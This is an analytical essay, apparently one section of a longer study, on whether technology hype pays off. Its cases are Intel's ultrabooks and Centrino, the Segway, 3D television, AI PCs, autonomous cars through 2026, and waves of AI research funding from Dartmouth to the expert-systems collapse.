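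Intel's campaign also brought some benefit to people outside it, including customers of AMD, its main competitor. In 2012 HP sold similar thin laptops as ultrabooks, with Intel processors, and as cheaper "Sleekbooks", with AMD processors.

Intel probably brought thin Windows laptops to market a year or more earlier and made their early parts cheaper, but most laptops would probably have become thin by about 2020 anyway. Notebookcheck similarly names both the MacBook Air and the ultrabook as the examples that manufacturers followed. A firmer estimate would require suppliers' records of what they had planned to build before Intel visited them.

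### Centrino

Intel's model for the ultrabook was Centrino, a label it introduced in March 2003. Manufacturers could use it only for laptops with a low-power Intel processor, supporting Intel chips and an Intel wireless card. At the time, few laptops had built-in Wi-Fi and few cafés or airports offered a connection. Built-in Wi-Fi and public connections were each more useful if the other was available, so this too was a coordination problem.

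Later accounts of what Intel spent on Centrino differ from press coverage at the time. Tom's Hardware describes a $150 million marketing effort, and Intel's 2011 press release mentions $300 million of venture investments. The earlier coverage reported $300 million for advertising and $150 million, announced in late 2002, for investment in wireless companies. The later accounts may have swapped the two figures. This affects comparisons with the ultrabook because Tom's Hardware presents Intel's $300 million for the ultrabook as double its spending on Centrino's promotion, which is true only if Centrino's marketing cost $150 million.

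Centrino was a commercial success, and wireless laptops became normal within a few years. But Apple had offered Wi-Fi in its laptops since 1999, and the technology was already spreading when Intel began promoting it. Buyers wanted Wi-Fi and could see at once what it did for them, so Intel only had to commit to it. Intel's promise was so modest that it was hardly hype. Centrino suggests that vision marketing works best when the vision needs the least exaggeration.

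### The Segway

The Segway was a two-wheeled electric vehicle that kept its standing rider upright. Rumours of a secret device that would change how people lived had circulated for months before the inventor Dean Kamen unveiled it in December 2001. The investor John Doerr had predicted that Kamen's company would reach $1 billion in sales faster than any other in history. The factory could build up to 40,000 Segways a month. By the time production ended in 2020, the company had sold about 140,000, which the factory could have built in three and a half months.

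The Segway balanced as promised, so there was no unsolved research problem. Dean Kamen's team had developed the balancing method earlier, for a wheelchair that could climb stairs, so the later publicity didn't lead to it. Investors had also put in their money before the public knew what the product was, so any hype that attracted them came from the private pitch.

The Segway's main problem was lack of demand. It cost about $5,000 and a bicycle did much the same job, so even a city that welcomed it would have had few customers. The company could not learn this from publicity before it built the factory. Coordination was also part of the difficulty. The Segway was too fast for many pavements and too slow for most roads, and while many US states changed their laws to allow it, San Francisco banned it from pavements before most people could buy one.

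Segway survived as part of the Chinese company Ninebot, which bought it in 2015 and became a large maker of the electric scooters that later became common in many cities. However, most of these scooters have two wheels in line and don't balance themselves, so they owe more to cheap batteries and motors than to the Segway's central invention.

### 3D television

Television makers began promoting 3D sets heavily in January 2010, a few weeks after the release of the 3D film *Avatar*. Viewers needed special glasses. They also had little reason to buy a set without 3D programmes to watch, and broadcasters had little incentive to make these until people owned the sets.

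For a time, television manufacturers and broadcasters coordinated on 3D. Manufacturers shipped about 2 million 3D sets in 2010, 24 million in 2011 and 41 million in 2012, according to DisplaySearch, and the sports network ESPN opened a 3D channel. These shipments were weak evidence of demand for 3D, because manufacturers were building it into their better televisions and many buyers got it whether they wanted it or not. ESPN closed its channel in 2013, and the BBC suspended its 3D programmes the same year because few people watched them. The last big manufacturers had stopped making 3D sets by 2017.

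Some of the trouble was technical. Viewers disliked wearing glasses at home, and nobody had a good way to show 3D to a whole room without them. One could therefore call 3D television a research problem that companies tried to treat as a coordination problem. But even people who already had the glasses seldom used them, so demand was probably weak as well. This suggests that shipments are a poor test of step 4. The same caution applies to thin laptops, because by the late 2010s shoppers could not easily buy thick ones.

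### AI PCs

An AI PC is a personal computer with a neural processing unit (NPU), a part of the processor that runs artificial intelligence models efficiently on the machine itself. In October 2023 Intel announced a programme to help software companies bring AI features to more than 100 million PCs by the end of 2025. Microsoft followed in May 2024 with Copilot+, a label for PCs with a fast enough NPU and at least 16 gigabytes of memory.

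The plan resembles the one for ultrabooks. A chip maker wanted a reason for people to replace computers that still worked, and it needed other companies to provide that reason. Software developers would write for the NPU only if many people had one. The industry has largely solved this half of the problem, because the main processor makers now build NPUs into most of their new laptop chips.

Forecasts for AI PCs have again come down. In September 2024 Gartner expected manufacturers to ship 114 million of them in 2025, or 43 percent of all PCs. By August 2025 it had cut this to 77.8 million, or 31 percent, and predicted 55 percent for 2026. These percentages depend heavily on the definition of an AI PC. In mid-2024 the hardware news site TechPowerUp reported a projection that only 40 percent of new computers would be capable of AI by 2028.

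A rising market share for AI PCs would not show that people want the AI features. Microsoft ended free support for Windows 10 in October 2025, so many owners needed a new computer, and new computers increasingly came with an NPU. TechPowerUp judged in 2024 that battery life was still the main selling point. In a survey of 6,000 people in Britain, France and Germany that Intel published in November 2024, 86 percent had never heard of an AI PC or never used one. People who owned one spent longer on routine digital tasks than people with ordinary PCs. Intel said the owners had not yet learned to use the features well, but the computers were not assigned at random, so the owners may also have had more to do.

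In January 2026 Kevin Terwilliger, Dell's head of product, said that consumers were not buying computers for AI and that the term probably confused them. Yet every new model Dell was announcing had an NPU. Memory also became much more expensive as chip makers turned towards AI data centres, which made it harder to offer a 16-gigabyte minimum at a low price.

So far the AI PC looks most like 3D television, because manufacturers can add the feature more easily than they can give people a reason to use it. Its prospects are better in one respect, since new software can make an NPU useful years after purchase, whereas the 3D feature of a television had no use without programmes. That depends partly on research to make small models that run on a laptop good enough to compete with larger ones in data centres. The useful measure is how often owners run anything on the NPU, which sales figures do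 not include.

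## The history of autonomous cars, 1939 to 2026

Self-driving cars needed both invention and coordination, whereas thin laptops mainly needed coordination. For most of the cars' history, missing technology was the bigger obstacle. Governments and companies have promised self-driving cars for more than 85 years, long enough that we can follow some of the engineers from one abandoned programme to the next.

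### Public visions before Google

At the 1939 New York World's Fair, General Motors opened Futurama, a ride over a huge model of America as it might look in 1960. The designer, Norman Bel Geddes, imagined motorways on which radio control would keep cars a safe distance apart. The exhibit was vision marketing, since GM paid for it and stood to sell more cars if people believed in it. The journalist Walter Lippmann remarked that GM had spent a small fortune to convince Americans that they would have to rebuild their cities and highways with public money.

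The motorways were built after Congress funded the Interstate network in 1956. But federal road engineers had sent Congress their own plan for a national network the month the fair opened, so GM deserves little credit for the idea. Automatic control made far less progress. In the 1950s GM and the electronics company RCA tested cars that followed a cable in the road, and researchers at Ohio State University refined the method into the 1970s. It worked on test tracks, but no government wanted to lay cable for cars that nobody owned, and nobody would buy such a car without the cable.

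DARPA, the US military's research agency, wanted a vehicle that could drive without guidance equipment built into the road. In 1983 it made the Autonomous Land Vehicle a showpiece of its new computing programme, and promised the army a scout vehicle that would one day cross open country by itself. The defence company Martin Marietta won the contract, initially worth about $10 million. In 1985 its eight-wheeled vehicle followed a kilometre of road at about 3 kilometres an hour, and by 1987 it could reach about 20. It still had trouble with shadows, and DARPA gave up on the project before the end of the decade.

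The same DARPA programme paid for work at Carnegie Mellon University, where Dean Pomerleau trained a neural network (software that learns from examples) to steer, using images of the road paired with a human driver's steering. In 1995 he and Todd Jochem crossed the United States in a minivan that steered itself for 98 percent of the way while they worked the pedals.

Europe's Prometheus project ran from 1987 to 1995 with about €750 million from governments and carmakers. Its full title included the words "unprecedented safety", and much of the work concerned traffic information and driver aids. The best self-driving cars came from Ernst Dickmanns in Munich, whose van had reached 96 kilometres an hour on an empty motorway in 1987, too early to be a result of Prometheus. The carmakers had been considering buried cables, and by Dickmanns's account his van persuaded them to try cameras. In 1995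 his team's Mercedes drove from Munich to Denmark. It drove itself for about 95 percent of the distance but needed human help every 9 kilometres on average. No carmaker could sell a car that needed help so often, but Daimler says the radar cruise control it introduced in the late 1990s came out of Prometheus.

The US Automated Highway System programme began with a 1991 request from Congress for a fully automated road or test track by 1997. A consortium that included GM, Carnegie Mellon and the University of California, Berkeley, planned to spend about $200 million, most of it federal. It met the deadline in August 1997 with a demonstration on 7.6 miles of closed carriageway near San Diego. Eight Buicks drove in a tight line at 65 miles an hour, following magnets set in the road, while Carnegie Mellon's vehicles used cameras and needed no magnets. The government withdrew soon afterwards to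 spend its money on nearer-term safety features.

In 2000 Congress set a goal that a third of the army's ground combat vehicles should operate without crews by 2015. The army fell far short, but the goal led DARPA to offer prizes. DARPA held the first race in March 2004, offering $1 million to the team whose driverless vehicle crossed 142 miles of the Mojave Desert fastest. The best entry, from Carnegie Mellon, got stuck after 7.4 miles. DARPA doubled the prize and ran a similar race 19 months later. Five vehicles finished, and a Stanford team led by Sebastian Thrun won. In the Urban Challenge of 2007, the vehicles had to obey traffic rules among other cars on a disused air base. Six finished, and Carnegie Mellon won, with GM as a sponsor.

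DARPA paid only about $5.5 million in prizes over the three contests, plus development grants to some of the 2007 teams. The contests drew plenty of press attention, but DARPA had promised a prize rather than a product, and it was hard to exaggerate what the vehicles could do when one got stuck on an embankment after seven miles.

People and methods from the contests spread widely. Thrun, Carnegie Mellon's Chris Urmson and several other competitors started Google's project in 2009. Bryan Salesky, also from the Carnegie Mellon team, co-founded Argo AI, which later worked for Ford. Kyle Vogt, who had worked on a 2004 entry as a student, co-founded Cruise, which GM bought. David Hall, who had entered his own truck, built a spinning lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance by timing reflected light. Most of the 2007 finishers carried one.

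This is strong evidence for step 4 of the five-step claim, because the work lasted in a form we can trace by name. It is weaker evidence for hype. Carnegie Mellon's team had grown out of 20 years of public research grants, and the most extravagant vision, Futurama, contributed least. (Anyone who works backwards from Google will also tend to find DARPA. Prometheus spent far more, and its influence went mainly into driver assistance, where it is harder to trace.)

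### Company promises from 2012 to 2020

Google funded its self-driving car project for almost two years before the public heard of it in October 2010. By then, its cars had covered 140,000 miles. Promises with specific dates came later, mostly between 2016 and 2019.

| Date | Promise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| September 2012 | Google: people will experience self-driving cars within a handful of years | Driverless rides for the public around Phoenix from October 2020 |
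| August 2016 | Ford: a car with no steering wheel or pedals, in volume, for ride-hailing in 2021 | Never launched. Argo AI closed in October 2022 |
| October 2016 | Tesla: a car will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla gave no such demonstration by the deadline |
| November 2017 | GM: a driverless taxi service in dense cities in 2019 | Cruise opened to the public in San Francisco in 2022, and stopped in October 2023 |
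| November 2017 | Uber: up to 24,000 Volvos for its self-driving fleet between 2019 and 2021 | Uber handed the unit to a start-up, Aurora, in December 2020 |
| April 2019 | Tesla: more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | First supervised rides in June 2025, and about 1,300 vehicles by December 2026 |

As early as April 2019, Ford's chief executive, Jim Hackett, admitted that the company had overestimated how soon autonomous vehicles would arrive.

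In August 2016 Ford promised to launch an autonomous car in 2021, and six months later it committed $1 billion to Argo AI. This order roughly matches van Lente's promise-requirement cycle, since a company that has publicly promised a car needs somebody to build it. GM, by contrast, bought Cruise 20 months before promising a self-driving service.

GM's promise may still have attracted outside investment. In May 2018, six months after GM set its 2019 target, the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to put $2.25 billion into Cruise, with $1.35 billion of it due only when the cars were ready for commercial use. SoftBank behaved like the investors in Van Balen's study, who liked a bold vision but kept their first stake small.

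Uber hired about 40 people from Carnegie Mellon's robotics engineering centre in 2015, including its director. They kept their expertise, but the centre, which did public research, lost a large part of its staff. This is one of the few cases of displacement in which we can count the people who moved.

### What the $80 billion consisted of

Brookings' *Gauging investment in self-driving cars* (2017), often cited in writing about the autonomous car boom, found more than 160 deals announced between August 2014 and June 2017, with announced values approaching $80 billion. The data came from press reports, company filings and a database of start-ups. According to the paper, the true total was probably higher, because companies rarely publish what they spend on this research and the search covered only sources in English.

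Ausick, in *Investment in Self-Driving Vehicles Near $80 Billion in Past 3 Years*, puts the total at $76 billion and reports that the accompanying spreadsheet lists 56 investments. Two deals make up most of the total. The larger was the chipmaker Qualcomm's $47 billion deal to buy NXP. Ausick wrote that Qualcomm "paid" this sum, but it had only agreed to pay it, and it abandoned the deal in July 2018 without approval from China's regulators. NXP was the largest supplier of chips to carmakers, but most of those chips had nothing to do with self-driving, and it also made chips for bank cards and phones.

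The second was Intel's $15.3 billion purchase of Mobileye, an Israeli company that was already making a profit from driver assistance. This deal went through, but the money went to Mobileye's shareholders. Ausick also lists three investments that were mostly about things other than autonomous cars. German carmakers and Intel put $3.39 billion into HERE, a digital mapping company, GM put $500 million into the ride-hailing company Lyft, and Apple put $1 billion into Lyft's Chinese counterpart, Didi.

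| | Starting from $76 billion | Starting from $80 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Without NXP | $29.0 billion | $33.0 billion |
| Also without Mobileye | $13.7 billion | $17.7 billion |
| Also without HERE, Lyft and Didi | $8.8 billion | $12.8 billion |

The last three had some bearing on self-driving, since driverless cars use detailed maps, and GM and Lyft said they would work on driverless technology together. So $9 billion is a low estimate of what remains and $18 billion a high one. The remainder is not all engineering. It includes $1 billion for Cruise, most of which went to Cruise's owners, and Ford's $1 billion for Argo AI, which Ford planned to spread over five years.

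Brookings identified 2016 as a tipping point for investment in self-driving cars, and predicted that investment in 2018 alone should be "substantially more" than the $80 billion of the previous three years. But about four fifths of that $80 billion came from two deals, the agreement to buy the chip company NXP in October 2016 and the Mobileye deal the following March. Brookings, a research institute with nothing to sell, had taken the NXP agreement as a sign of a boom in self-driving cars and assumed the trend would continue.

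A list of deals also tends to miss what companies spend on their own staff. According to Ausick, Google spent about $1.1 billion on its project between 2009 and 2015, and this figure is probably low. That is less than 2 percent of the Brookings total, although the project went on to produce the largest driverless service in the United States.

In February 2020 the technology news site The Information estimated that about 30 companies had spent at least $16 billion on developing autonomous vehicles, with Waymo, Cruise and Uber responsible for around half. This is the most useful of the well-known totals for step 3, because it tries to measure spending on development. Two years later Bloomberg cited a figure from the consultancy McKinsey of $100 billion invested in the industry, and other reports give figures as high as $160 billion.

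These totals can all be right because they count different things. Suppose investors put $1 billion into a start-up, which spends $600 million on engineering before a carmaker buys it for $3 billion. Counting development spending gives $600 million, counting money raised gives $1 billion, and adding up deals gives $4 billion. The period matters too, since Brookings stopped counting in 2017, before most of the large funding rounds. To learn how much engineering the hype paid for, we would have to subtract from the $16 billion what Google and the others would have spent anyway, but nobody has published that figure.

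Some of the development money merely raised the pay of scarce specialists. Google had promised its early team bonuses tied to the project's value, and Anthony Levandowski, one of the founding engineers, received about $120 million. He left in 2016 and started a self-driving truck company, which Uber bought within months.

### Closures and what they left behind

Argo AI had more than 2,000 employees when Ford and its partner Volkswagen stopped funding it in October 2022. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion and then hired about 550 of the staff to work on driver assistance. Uber had already given its self-driving unit and $400 million to Aurora in exchange for shares in December 2020, two and a half years after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian. Aurora began running driverless lorries in Texas in 2025.

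GM put more than $10 billion into Cruise between 2016 and 2024. In October 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, and the state suspended Cruise's permits. GM stopped funding the taxi business 14 months later. GM kept some of the engineers to improve Super Cruise, its driver assistance system.

Apple worked on a car for about ten years and cancelled it in February 2024, after spending more than $10 billion according to The New York Times. Apple said little publicly about the project and never announced the car, yet it spent about as much as GM, which had announced a launch date. That is hard to explain if publicity makes companies spend, though Apple's managers could read about other companies' plans, and the general excitement may have kept them going.

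Most of what survived is less ambitious than what the companies had promised. Former Argo and Cruise engineers now work on systems that need a driver. The lidar sensor that the 2007 teams used cost about $75,000, and by 2025 the Chinese manufacturer Hesai was selling one for under $200. Chinese carmakers contributed a lot to the recent part of that price drop by fitting lidar to ordinary electric cars for driver assistance. American robotaxi companies paid for some of the early models but bought too few sensors to create a mass market.

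All this is reasonable evidence of lasting value, but it doesn't show that it was worth the price. GM could have hired engineers directly to work on Super Cruise for far less than $10 billion.

### Waymo's service in late 2026

Google's project became a separate company, Waymo, in 2016. According to Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, it had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026, served 15 American cities and averaged more than half a million paid rides a week. It was also testing in London and Tokyo. In February, when it served six metropolitan areas, Waymo wrote in *Accelerating our global growth* (2026) that it was "laying the groundwork" for service in more than 20 additional cities that year. It had added nine by October, which is fast growth but may still leave it short of 20. Because Waymo promised only to lay the groundwork, it is hard to say what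 would count as a miss.

Waymo gave a record 1.53 million rides in California in September. But Hubbard reports that it gave 3 percent fewer rides from July to September than in the previous three months, partly because it had stopped using freeways for more than two months. Its cars still drove 18 percent more miles, and the share of miles with no rider aboard rose from 41.1 to 47.9 percent.

Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have outgrown demand, that cars may have been exploring new territory, or that the freeway pause may have left them badly distributed. The first explanation would worry investors most, but the regulator's data can't distinguish between the three. Empty miles also use up staff time, because the need for remote help rises with miles driven rather than passengers carried. Waymo's remote workers helped stopped cars 161,824 times in the quarter, or about 4 times per 100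 rides.

Waymo made an unusually specific projection in *Meet our newest self-driving vehicle* (2018), which said the company would add up to 20,000 Jaguar I-PACE cars "in the next few years", enough for about a million trips on a typical day. The Columbian reported that Jaguar would deliver them from 2020 to 2022, and Korosec (2018) also expected all 20,000 within the first two years of operation. Two months later Waymo also announced a deal for up to 62,000 Chrysler minivans.

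| | Projection for the Jaguars, by about 2022 | Whole fleet, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | Up to 20,000 | About 4,000 |
| Trips per day | About 1,000,000 | About 71,000 |
| Trips per car per day | 50 | About 18 |

Four years after the projected date, Waymo has a fifth of the cars and about 7 percent of the trips that were forecast. It never bought most of the Jaguars. CBT News' *Waymo will double its robotaxi fleet by 2026* reported in 2025 that the final shipment would help bring the fleet to 3,500.

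The assumed number of trips per car is the most revealing part, because regulators and suppliers had no control over it. A journalist could have done most of the following calculation in 2018. Fifty trips a day is one every 29 minutes, day and night. Rides with a passenger in California now average 4.25 miles, so 50 of them would cover about 210 miles. With the present share of empty driving, the car would travel about 410 miles. An I-PACE can go about 230 miles on a charge, so it would have had to recharge at least once a day and still keep up that rate of trips.

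Waymo now plans to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, according to people who spoke to the news site Semafor, whose report Stumpf summarises. If each car still made 18 trips a day, the fleet would make about 360,000 a day, a little over a third of the million.

### Waymo's record against human drivers

Waymo publishes its own comparison of its cars with human drivers. The latest version covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Waymo takes its crashes from reports that US regulators require, and calculates how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from Waymo's published rates and differences.

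| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | About 1,024 | About 183 | 82% |
| An airbag inflated in any vehicle | About 437 | About 80 | 82% |

These counts include crashes that were the other driver's fault. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes were rear-end collisions, for which the reduction was only 48 percent.

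The human figures come from police reports, which miss many crashes. Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes to allow for the estimated 32 percent that go unreported. It does not correct the rates for serious injuries or for crashes that set off airbags, which if anything makes its own record on those measures look worse by comparison. It also adjusts for its cars driving more in some parts of a city than in others.

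Other choices could favour Waymo. The human rates exclude freeways, which have fewer crashes per mile, so any freeway miles in Waymo's total make the comparison slightly too favourable to the company. When Waymo can't obtain the police report on a crash, it classes the severity as unknown, and its count could therefore miss a few serious injuries. That count includes only three serious crashes, so a few more would change the percentage, though six would still be about 90 percent below the human figure.

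The reduction also varies by city. Waymo's injury crash rate was 90 percent below the human rate in San Francisco and 65 percent below it in Los Angeles. Waymo's rates in the two cities were fairly similar, but the human rate was 2.7 times as high in San Francisco as in Los Angeles. The human average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars, so a careful driver in a new car would be harder to beat.

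Waymo's crash rates include miles driven with nobody in the car, whereas someone who drives to work has no empty miles. If half of Waymo's miles are empty, its injury crash rate per occupied mile is twice its rate per mile overall, or about 1.3 per million miles compared with 3.8 for human drivers. That is still around 64 percent lower, but the reduction is smaller than the headline figure.

The regulator's data support the same conclusion. Hubbard reports 201 Waymo collisions of any kind in California from July to September, down from 291 in the previous quarter, even though the cars drove more.

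Waymo's cars have not yet driven far enough to compare deaths. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would have caused only about three over the same distance. For step 5, the benefit so far is about 55 serious crashes avoided, for an investment of many billions of dollars. The case for that investment therefore depends on the service becoming much larger and staying as safe.

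### Tesla's driverless service

Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, using 10 to 12 cars with an employee in each to supervise. Fourteen months later, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that the Austin cars seemed to be operating without supervision. Tesla's own count of unsupervised miles rose from 380,000 in late July 2026 to more than a million by 3 September, according to *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026).

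On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, notes that the company did not say whether the total included supervised driving. Waymo drove about that far each month in California alone between July and September, when it covered 33.3 million miles. Kothari puts Tesla's fleet at more than 1,300 vehicles, a figure from a website that relies partly on sightings by the public. The fleet includes the Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals, which runs in Austin and Dallas.

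Some of the service areas offer less service than their maps suggest. In October, Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion* that Tesla had drawn its new Houston area in the shape of a rocket and had 34 cars to cover it.

Tesla is nonetheless growing quickly. It reached 10 million miles about 18 months after its first robotaxi rides, while Waymo needed ten years, although Tesla's figure leaves out the years it had already spent developing driver assistance. Musk promised that Tesla would have a million robotaxis in 2020. Six years after that date, the fleet is about 0.1 percent of that size. His 2025 pay package again includes a target of a million.

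### Whether steady funding explains the result better

A very profitable company has paid for Waymo for 17 years, which explains its success more simply than hype does. Google and its parent company, Alphabet, funded the project without outside investors until March 2020. By then, Waymo had been carrying some passengers in Arizona in driverless cars for months. Most of the outside money came after that, when investors could evaluate a working service as well as a vision.

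Alphabet still provides a large share of Waymo's funding. Waymo raised $5.6 billion from Alphabet and others in October 2024 (Heinzl and Ludlow, 2024) and $16 billion in February 2026. The February announcement named three outside firms as leaders of the round, but *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (Bloomberg, 2026) says Alphabet was to contribute $13 billion. If so, outsiders supplied less than a fifth of the money. The round valued Waymo at $126 billion. Five years earlier, analysts had valued it at about $30 billion (Fortune, 2026).

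Few companies could afford to keep losing money at this rate. Alphabet's Other Bets division, which includes Waymo and some smaller businesses, lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, as Hong (2026) reported in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*. The loss was nearly twice what Google is believed to have spent on its autonomous cars in the project's first seven years, but equal to only about 5 percent of Alphabet's operating profit for the quarter. In October Waymo took out its first loan, for $5 billion.

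Money was clearly necessary, but it wasn't enough. Apple was richer than Google for most of this period and had nothing to show for ten years of spending. GM had more experience making cars than either, and it stopped after eight years. Google also started six or seven years before most of its rivals, with many of the best people from the DARPA contests. Alphabet's long support was also partly a result of Waymo's progress, since companies are more patient with projects that are going well. If a Waymo car had caused a crash like Uber's in 2018, Alphabet might have stopped too.

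Hype may have helped Waymo in ways that don't show up in its accounts. Google lobbied for the laws that allowed self-driving cars in Nevada in 2011 and California in 2012, and legislators were probably more willing to pass them because the idea was exciting. Rivals' announcements may also have made Alphabet reluctant to give up its lead, but we would need the minutes of its budget meetings to know whether they did. The public vision did not start the project, and the companies that made the boldest promises with target dates after 2015 mostly closed their programmes or delivered many years late.

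Tesla, which had no rich parent company, fits the case for hype much better. From October 2016 it sold buyers an option called Full Self-Driving, for a capability that did not yet exist, and by 2022 it was charging $15,000 for it. Investors who expected robotaxis also supported the share price, which let Tesla raise money more cheaply by selling new shares. The vision brought in cash, some of which paid for engineers and computers, and a small driverless service eventually appeared. But many of the customers who paid in 2016 had sold or scrapped their cars before Tesla carried its first passenger without a supervisor.

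## The history of funding for artificial intelligence research

The DARPA programme that paid for the Autonomous Land Vehicle in the 1980s was partly a response to a Japanese research plan. Artificial intelligence (AI) research depended on a handful of government agencies for most of its first three decades, so we can trace fairly closely how officials responded to the promises made about it, both when they increased funding and when they stopped it.

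### Early promises and military money

Artificial intelligence took its name from a 1955 funding application, in which John McCarthy and three colleagues asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a summer project at Dartmouth College. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, says the name was a marketing term from the start, because it tied together diverse problems and set the group apart from the neighbouring field of cybernetics.

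In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, 29 years after their deadline.

It is less clear that such predictions brought in the money. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh writes that in the 1960s DARPA (then ARPA) reportedly spent more on AI than all other funders worldwide combined. MIT and Stanford received most of this money, without formal competition or any commitment to specific results. In the University of Edinburgh thesis *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, Galanos (2023) quotes Newell recalling that his group told the agency only "in sort of general terms" what it would do with the money. In van Lente's terms, the funders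 accepted the promise but never turned it into requirements. The military was also paying for most American computing research, and AI's share of that funding was small. Good connections may have mattered as much as the predictions.

### The cuts after ALPAC and Lighthill

In the usual history of AI, researchers promised too much, sponsors lost patience, and the field went through two "AI winters", from about 1974 to 1980 and from about 1987 to 1993.

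An earlier and narrower cut, to machine translation research, fits this story best. Some early researchers had hoped to translate Russian by treating it as English in code. In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), a panel sponsored by the Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the CIA, found machine translation slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. American funding for it then mostly ended. Disappointment is a good explanation for this cut because the sponsors had wanted a particular service and could compare the machines with human translators. But other AI research kept growing, and more than 600 people attended the first International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 1969.

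In 1973 the applied mathematician Sir James Lighthill reviewed the field for Britain's Science Research Council. He reported a "pronounced feeling of disappointment" among researchers and blamed a failure to recognise the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities grows so fast that methods that work on toy problems can fail on real ones. A program that chooses among ten moves has 100 sequences of two moves to consider, but 10 billion sequences of ten.

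Britain then withdrew much of its support for AI. Haigh, drawing on the historian Jon Agar, writes that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify taking money away from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, which suggests that the cuts were not simply a punishment for hype. Galanos adds that Edinburgh's senior researchers had been quarrelling and that the council knew about it. A retired researcher who had worked with all four departments involved thought this rivalry had contributed to the report. Overpromising still played a part, because researchers who had presented narrow results as steps towards general intelligence were easy to attack.

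Lighthill's report probably did not cause a winter anywhere else. The AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society for computer scientists, had 1,241 members when the report came out and about 3,500 by mid-1978. Membership measures interest, not funding, so a few elite laboratories could have lost money while the field grew. In the United States, Congress is a more likely cause of any cuts than Lighthill. During the Vietnam War, it became worried about military influence on universities and restricted the defence agencies to research with a direct military use.

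AI research in Britain suffered, and several leading researchers emigrated. Geoffrey Hinton, who had started his doctorate at Edinburgh in the year Lighthill began work, could not find a job after finishing it and left for the United States. He studied neural networks, which most AI researchers then considered eccentric.

### Japan's Fifth Generation and the replies to it

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers. Earlier generations had used valves, transistors, integrated circuits, and then microprocessors. The new machines were meant to draw inferences from stored knowledge and communicate with people in ordinary language.

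Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford was the Japanese project's most effective publicist in the United States. He was the leading developer of expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human experts. He warned Congress about the project, and in 1983 he and the writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*, which sold about half a million copies. They thought the project was unlikely to succeed completely in ten years, but that even partial success could let Japan dominate the market, and they wanted an American national programme in response. Feigenbaum was using Japan's vision for vision marketing of his own, since his field stood to gain from such a programme and he co-founded three companies.

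Fear of Japan made Congress more willing to pay, but DARPA already had its own reasons to act. Robert Kahn, who ran its computing office, had long believed that computers would transform society, and he thought that chips, parallel computers and AI were all close to major advances. He would probably have proposed something similar without Japan's project. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, doubted that the project would have as much impact as Japan's cars and stereos, because so much of it concerned the Japanese language. But according to the historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, whom Galanos quotes, it offered a "potential political lever for attracting new money".

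| Programme | Approximate budget | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation, Japan, 1982–1992 | More than ¥50 billion (about $400 million) | Computers that reason and use ordinary language | Working parallel machines with few commercial users |
| Strategic Computing, US, 1983–1993 | $1 billion | Military systems that combine AI with faster computers | Good progress on speech recognition, but no working combination of the parts |
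| Alvey, Britain, 1983–1988 | £350 million, £150 million of it from industry | Better chips, software and knowledge-based systems | Closer links between firms and universities, but little commercial success |
| ESPRIT, European Community, first phase 1984–1988 | 1.5 billion ECU (the forerunner of the euro), half from industry | Cross-border research in information technology | Further phases until 1998 |

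Each program launched in response had a bigger budget than the Japanese project, though these programs also covered a lot of research on ordinary chips and software. This is the clearest case of a vision in one country helping to release money in others. The governments that funded the programs were afraid of being left behind, and few of their officials could judge whether the Japanese machines would work.

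Kahn's plan for Strategic Computing closely resembled van Lente's promise-requirement cycle. Military applications would set the requirements for the AI, the AI would set them for the computers, and the computers would set them for the chips. But DARPA's planners admitted that success depended on technological breakthroughs, which nobody can schedule. For example, DARPA gave the company Teknowledge almost $2 million to develop a framework for building expert systems in any field. Industry found some use for the software, but nobody produced the general-purpose system that Kahn had promised.

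The Japanese project's specialised machines soon lost much of their advantage because ordinary processors improved so quickly. McCorduck later argued that the project's main achievement was to train a generation of young scientists. This training was a spillover, which the ministry could have funded without promising a new kind of computer.

British planners had learned to be careful with words, so the Alvey programme put a lot of money into AI but called it "intelligent knowledge-based systems". One researcher told Galanos that researchers hated the name but took the money. Even Lighthill approved this time, because the proposals were directly linked to industry's needs. Galanos suggests that Alvey and ESPRIT escaped a reputation for failure partly because they had made fewer promises about AI. Two programmes with similar results can therefore differ a lot in overshoot, because it depends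 as much on what they promised as on what they achieved.

### The collapse of the late 1980s

Haigh regards this as the only real AI winter. In *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM), he traces it largely to the cost of running expert systems. The best known, XCON, began with 480 rules and configured Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) computers to match customers' orders. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year, but by 1989 it needed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems. Other companies that bought software to replace scarce experts had to hire new experts to maintain it.

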